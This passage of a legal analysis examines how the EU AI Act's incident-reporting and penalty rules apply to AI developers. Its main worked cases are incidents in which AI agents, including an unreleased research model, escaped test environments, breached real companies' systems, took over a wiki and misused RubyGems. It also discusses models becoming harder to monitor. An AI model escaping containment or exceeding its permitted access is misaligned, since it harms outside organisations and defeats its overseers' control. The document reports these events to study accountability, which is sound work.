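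If the researchers are right, the RubyGems incident was probably a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had acknowledged its agents' involvement by 12 September, so the five-day reporting period ended on 17 September at the latest, one day before Euractiv published its article. If OpenAI is right, its agents misused a public service and the case is closer to the wiki incident. The freeze on registrations does not change this, because the disruption ended after four days and so was not irreversible.

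The four OpenAI and Anthropic cases that became public between July and September compare as follows:

| Incident | Company confirmed it publicly | Contact with the Commission | Most plausible category | First report due under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 21 July | Briefing before that date; a report, date unknown | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Anthropic's three companies | 30 July | Briefing before that date; no report confirmed | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
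| German wiki | 5 September | Accounts of a report conflict | Near miss, or possibly a serious breach | None, or 5 days |
| RubyGems | By 12 September | No report as of 18 September; AI Office in contact with OpenAI | Disputed | None, or 5 days |

### Unreleased models and internal tests

All of this assumes that Article 55 applied to the models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". OpenAI had never released that model, and the most important legal question these incidents raise is whether the Act covers it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

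The Act's wording gives companies a good argument that the reporting duty does not cover models before their release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. That exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a test in a closed environment. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. He thinks experts have not yet agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing.

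The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that companies must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Recital 115 supports the same reading for incident reports, since it refers to a model's "development or use". Article 52 also supports it, by requiring a company to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or once the company knows that it will. That can happen before training has finished, so the legislators evidently did not expect every obligation to wait for the release.

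Comparing the article with its recital helps the Commission less than it first appears to. Article 55(1)(b), on assessing and mitigating risks, expressly includes risks from a model's development. The reporting duty in the next point, Article 55(1)(c), does not mention development. Only the recital mentions it in connection with reporting, and a recital cannot extend the article.

The dispute can also be avoided, because under the Commission's guidelines a company can place a model on the market without selling it to anyone. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives several examples, including using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that has an unreleased model write the code for its chatbot might well meet this test, but one that only checks whether the model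 can hack probably doesn't.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally. It then considers possible objections to them, chiefly the exceptions for research and development. The strength of these arguments depends on what the company does with the model, so a single answer is unlikely to fit all internal models.

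On balance, the Commission's reading is reasonable for a model that the company later releases, but weak for one that it never releases. When an incident happens, nobody may know whether the model will be released. If a model escapes from a test in March and the company decides in September to release it, the Commission would say that the report was due in March, while the company would say that the model was still a research project then. The most alarming incidents could also be the ones that a company never has to report, because they lead it to abandon the model.

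### Was Hugging Face a lucky case?

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The facts of the case support both claims.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and Arnold and Llerena distinguish it from the "unreleased" research model. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the EU market, its internal test of Sol falls under the Act, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only testing before release. OpenAI might argue that it was testing a different product because it had switched off the safety filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. That would be a poor argument, since the underlying trained model was the same.

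The agents also broke into a real company, which brought the incident within the cybersecurity category. The duty to report would have been doubtful if either fact had been different. If the research model had escaped alone, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not apply to it. If the agents had reached the internet and spent five days reading public websites, they would have caused no listed harm and not obviously breached anyone else's systems, although OpenAI's controls would have failed in the same way. Whether the AI Office learns of an escape would then depend on which model escaped and what it did next.

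This gap matters because unreleased models are often the most capable ones a company has. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers may also run them with fewer safeguards, particularly in tests of how dangerous they are. GovAI recommends that reporting laws expressly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. Adding "development or use" to Article 55(1)(c) would settle most of the argument about unreleased models, but would require amending the Act.

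The Commission could also insist on its reading and wait for a company to challenge it in court. That may be enough for now with the Code's signatories, because a company that has promised to follow the Code would find it awkward to argue publicly that its most powerful models are exempt.

### Reporting when the duty is doubtful

Hennis assumes that OpenAI filed a report on the wiki, and asks why a company would report something it probably did not have to. One reason is that, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Another is that OpenAI had just announced that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and a narrow reading of the Act would have looked inconsistent with that.

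There are also practical reasons to report. The wiki was in the news by 7 September, so the AI Office would have learned of it anyway. An unnecessary report takes a few days of staff time, whereas failing to file a required one can lead to a fine. A company that reports early can also explain the incident before its critics do.

The arguments against reporting are mostly about litigation. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also mentions a lawsuit over the breach. A report on how the safeguards failed could help OpenAI's legal opponents, despite the Code's disclaimer.

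Euractiv reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Hennis about OpenAI's reporting habits. It says the company reported only the most serious known incident and did not report the wiki or RubyGems incidents, which suggests that OpenAI interprets the duty fairly narrowly. Both interpretations are plausible, and which is right depends largely on whether the wiki report exists. This is a good reason for the AI Office to publish at least a dated list of the reports it has received, which it could do without revealing trade secrets.

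In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework within weeks. It published the framework on 16 September, together with further examples of misaligned behaviour. According to Euractiv, the framework is an internal procedure meant to speed up incident reporting.

OpenAI's framework could help to cover incidents that fall below the legal reporting threshold. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Fortune (2026), although the AI Act may have. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that legislators should expand existing laws. His concern is reasonable, because OpenAI can change its framework at any time and the framework does not bind its competitors. On 18 September, two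 days after OpenAI published the framework, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test.

A company's own framework cannot narrow Article 55 either. It may even make the reporting duty harder to avoid, because a developer whose policy ranks an event among its most serious would struggle to persuade the AI Office that the event was too minor to report.

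### The Commission's questions

The German article *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks. The requests covered Hugging Face and the three companies in the Anthropic incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made them more widely known. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed insufficient.

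Reports under Article 55 are mandatory, so the word "voluntarily" suggests that the AI Office either was referring to other documents or did not regard what it had received as formal reports. However, press accounts often use such words loosely, so the wording is weak evidence for either explanation.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for additional information. Uuk, summarising an article by Maximilian Henning, lists what it wanted to know:

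- how many incidents had happened
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- what they could say about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These may be follow-up questions within the October inquiry rather than a separate inquiry, since later coverage mentions only the October requests. The question about the number of incidents is the most revealing, because it suggests the AI Office doubted that companies had reported everything they should. It had good reason to doubt this after the RubyGems incident, which outside researchers made public four months after it happened.

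The question about changed practices concerns corrective measures, which a report should already cover. The last question extends beyond any single incident. A company can report only what it notices, so if models become harder to monitor, companies could report fewer incidents even as more occur.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

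According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Investigating them on that basis would be shrewd, because the duty to assess risks expressly covers a model's development, unlike the duty to report incidents. Such an investigation could establish whether the Act applies to unreleased models. But it could also end without deciding whether OpenAI should have reported the wiki or RubyGems incidents, or how many days it had to do so.

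## Detecting and penalising missing, late or incomplete reports

Both reporting duties rely on the company with the most to lose from a report. The provider has to notice the event, connect it to its product and decide that it is serious. If it fails at any of these steps, the authority receives no report, and the provider looks the same from the outside as one that had no incident.

Late reports are easier to detect than missing ones because the authority has a document to check. Whether a report is late usually depends on when the provider became aware of the incident. Suppose an engineer at the CV-sorter firm writes in an internal ticket on 2 May 2028 that the tool marks down applicants for career breaks. The firm's lawyers open a file on 8 May, give that as the date of awareness, and report on 22 May. The 15-day limit ends on 23 May if it runs from 8 May, but on 17 May if it runs from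 2 May, which would make the report five days late. The Act does not specify whose knowledge within a company counts, but the engineer's should, so an authority should ask to see the ticket.

Article 73 permits an incomplete first report, so missing information alone is weak evidence of a breach. The authority has to find out what the provider knew when it filed, and whether it supplied the missing information once it could.

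### Other ways to learn of an incident

Authorities have several sources besides the provider, but not the same ones for systems and models:

| Source | High-risk systems | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from the public | Yes (Article 85) | No dedicated channel |
| Complaints from companies that build on a model | Yes, like anyone else | Yes (Article 89(2)) |
| Mandatory notices from deployers | Yes (Article 26(5)) | No |
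| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Journalists and outside researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts from the scientific panel | No | Yes (Article 90) |
| Information requests | Yes | Yes (Article 91) |
| On-site inspections | Yes | No express power |
| Technical testing | Yes | Yes (Article 92) |

The AI Office's public complaints tool covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises, as Latvijas Banka explains. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities. Affected people, companies and public-interest groups can use the tool. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page, they must identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail.

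The formal complaints channel is narrower for models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that companies that build on a model can complain about infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to report serious incidents. A start-up that traces discrimination to a model update could therefore complain if it suspects that the developer did not report it. A rejected applicant and the researchers who uncovered the takeover of the German wiki could not use that channel, but they can still write to the AI Office or publish what they found.

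The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer report anonymously, and the AI Office can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The tool may be the best source of information on missing reports, because an employee can know both that an incident happened and that managers decided not to report it.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an incident was reported, because incident reports are confidential. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but Commission officials say OpenAI told them beforehand. Only the authority can compare a public event with the reports it holds, so it should do so whenever it receives a complaint or reads about an incident in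 the news.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert concerns the risk rather than whether incidents were reported, but it can lead the Commission to ask questions that reveal an unreported incident.

Experience in aviation suggests that overlapping sources are useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which estimated that 91% of collisions reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air-traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. AI incidents are harder to detect than wildlife collisions, so the AI Act's authorities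 will probably have to rely on secondary sources more than aviation regulators do.

### Inspecting a company and testing a model

For systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. It can also order the company to keep all data needed for an investigation. The European Union spelled out these powers in July 2026. National authorities have similar inspection powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation.

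The Act contains no equivalent power to search a model provider's offices, but the Commission can ask for documents and test the model itself. For testing, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) mentions access to source code and model weights, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests.

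Such tests can show that a model is able to escape a closed environment, but not whether the company knew on 3 May that the model had escaped, which determines whether a report was late. To establish what the company knew, the AI Office depends on the company's own documents, unless a whistleblower comes forward. If the same company also sells a system that the AI Office supervises, an inspection of that system might uncover relevant emails. The Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the Act, but it must state the subject of an inspection in advance and could not use the system as a pretext.

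### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its power to request information from model providers on 24 August 2026. Published accounts differ on how many companies received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reports in more detail that the 30 or more companies received questions about copyright, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The two accounts are compatible if the spokesman was describing all the requests together.

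Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The safety questions covered:

- how developers protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

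None of these questions is directly about incident reports, but the last one comes close, because a company that does not monitor its model will have little to report. In October, Virkkunen described the AI Office's requests in almost the same terms, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews article. Press reports may therefore be confusing the August questions with the later ones about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

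Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, under Article 75a(3), a company does not have to answer a simple request, but any information it gives must be correct. It has to answer only if the AI Office makes the request by formal decision.

Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, makes no such distinction. In Osborne Clarke's text, paragraph 5 states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. A model provider is therefore legally obliged to answer even a "simple" request. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission sends a second request to a company that has not replied, and the company risks a fine only after that, so the Commission would probably not fine a provider for ignoring the first request.

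Requests for information under Article 91 could become the AI Office's best tool for finding missing reports. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation providers draw up under Article 55, including their records of serious incidents. The AI Office could ask every provider once a year to list the events it considered reporting and explain each decision. A provider that wrongly decided not to report an event would then have to disclose it or give a false answer, for which it could be fined.

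### Fines for model providers

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, this covers any infringement of the relevant provisions, so a missing, late or incomplete report can lead to a fine. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Article 101 has no lower maximum for small companies, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it.

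The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which matters in borderline cases such as the wiki. Unlike a company that never looked into the event, one that examined it promptly and recorded a sensible reason for treating it as a near miss has a good defence, even if the AI Office later disagrees.

Late reports are also difficult to penalise because the deadlines in the Code of Practice are not law. A signatory that reports a cybersecurity breach on day 8 instead of day 5 has broken a voluntary commitment. To fine it, the Commission would have to prove "undue delay" under Article 55. The Code would still be strong evidence of such delay, since the signatory had agreed that five days was feasible. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine, which should favour signatories that made a serious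 effort to comply.

The procedure is fairly quick by EU standards. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can reopen a case if it closed it based on incomplete or misleading information. The detailed rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

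### The missing entry in Article 99(4)

For high-risk systems, the Act's penalties for failing to report are weak. Article 99(4) lists the obligations whose breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The list includes a deployer's obligations under Article 26 but not a provider's duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. An ambulance service that fails to tell the authority about a death could therefore be fined up to this EU-wide maximum, while the Act sets no maximum fine for the software company that fails to report the same death.

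The duty can still be enforced, because Article 99(1) requires every member state to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. But each country decides whether a missing report leads to a fine or a warning, how high a fine can be, and whether an authority or a court imposes it. The same failure to report could therefore lead to a much larger fine in France than in Spain.

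Authorities also have two indirect routes to the EU-wide maximum fine, because Article 99(4) does cover providers' obligations under Article 16. One obligation is to have a quality management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents, so a provider without such procedures can be fined. Another, set out in Article 20, is to inform the authorities immediately on learning that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This obligation overlaps with Article 73 whenever the fault is still dangerous, but it is less useful if the provider repaired the system and did not report the incident, or reported it a week late. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, so an authority would be unwise to depend on either route.

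The legislators added other obligations to Article 99(4) in July 2026 but left Article 73 out again, so the gap may not be an oversight.

### Two providers that stay silent

The gap disappears when the AI Office supervises the system. Article 75c(4) lets the Office impose fines for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)", up to the same maximum. For example, two companies, each with a turnover of €2 billion, sell similar CV sorters. Both discover in 2029 that their tool rejects women unfairly, and neither reports it. One company built its sorter on its own general-purpose model, and the other used a competitor's.

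| | Own model | Competitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | AI Office | National authorities |
| Basis for a fine | Article 75c(4) | National law under Article 99(1) |
| Maximum for not reporting | €60 million | Depends on the country |
| Daily penalty for defying a decision | Up to about €274,000 | Depends on the country |
| Maximum for a misleading answer to the authority | €20 million | €20 million |
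| Time limit for a fine | 5 years | Depends on the country |

(The daily figure assumes that the limit is 5% of average daily turnover, which is the most sensible reading of an unclear sentence.)

The second company may have to report in several countries, so several authorities could penalise it, and its total fines could in principle exceed €60 million. But each authority must take into account fines that others have already imposed for the same infringement. The company might pay very little in a country with low penalties.

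Nothing about the harm justifies this difference. The applicants lost the same opportunities, and the failure to report was equally blameworthy whoever made the model. Adding Article 73 to the list in Article 99(4) would solve the problem. Until then, member states can achieve the same result by adopting the €15 million and 3% limits in their own laws, and they have until December 2027, when the first reports fall due.

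For small companies, the limit under Article 99 is the lower of the two figures rather than the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000 under the AI Office's supervision.

### Reporting to learn and reporting to punish

Heavier fines may discourage reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a review of nine safety-critical industries in the United States, distinguishes two goals of incident reporting. One is to help companies and regulators learn how to prevent similar harm, and the other is to hold the responsible company accountable through correction or penalties. Few systems pursue both, because the goals often require opposite designs. For example, a pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake may not admit it. The paper suggests that separate systems may work better, such as a voluntary one for sharing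 lessons and another through which citizens can trigger audits.

Reporting under Article 73 serves accountability more than learning, because reports are mandatory and go to an authority that can take the product off the market. The duty for systemic-risk models puts more emphasis on learning from incidents, at least for signatories of the Code, who must analyse the root cause of each one. But the AI Office receives this analysis and can also fine the provider, so the provider's lawyers will probably edit it before submission.

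The trade-off is less severe if companies lose more by staying silent than by reporting. The gap in Article 99(4) can give them the opposite incentive. A report may reveal that a hiring tool breached the Act's accuracy or data requirements, which can cost the provider 3% of its turnover. A provider that stays silent may face only whatever penalty national law prescribes, and only if somebody finds out, so a cynical one would keep quiet.

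Article 99(7) offsets this a little, because authorities must consider whether the company notified them of the infringement when they decide on a fine. Article 101 does not mention self-reporting, although the Commission could take it into account as a matter of proportionality. The Commission could help by publishing how large a reduction companies can expect. Nobody has to report near misses, so a reporting channel run by a body that cannot impose fines would probably attract far more information about them than the AI Office can.

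### Records that show a report was timely and complete

An auditor should start with the events the provider did not report, since those files show whether it applies the definition honestly. For any event, the provider should be able to produce:

- the first complaint, ticket or alert, with its original date and the name of whoever saw it
- a dated note of when the provider thought a causal link was likely, or why it ruled one out
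- the decision on whether the event was reportable, with the reasons and who made it
- every report it sent, with proof of the date and the reason for choosing that recipient
- a list of what was still unknown at the first report, and when the provider supplied it
- the version of the system or model involved, with its logs, and any notice to the authority before changes
- for models under the Code, the four-weekly updates, the date of resolution and the final report
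- evidence of routine monitoring, including which sources staff checked and how often.
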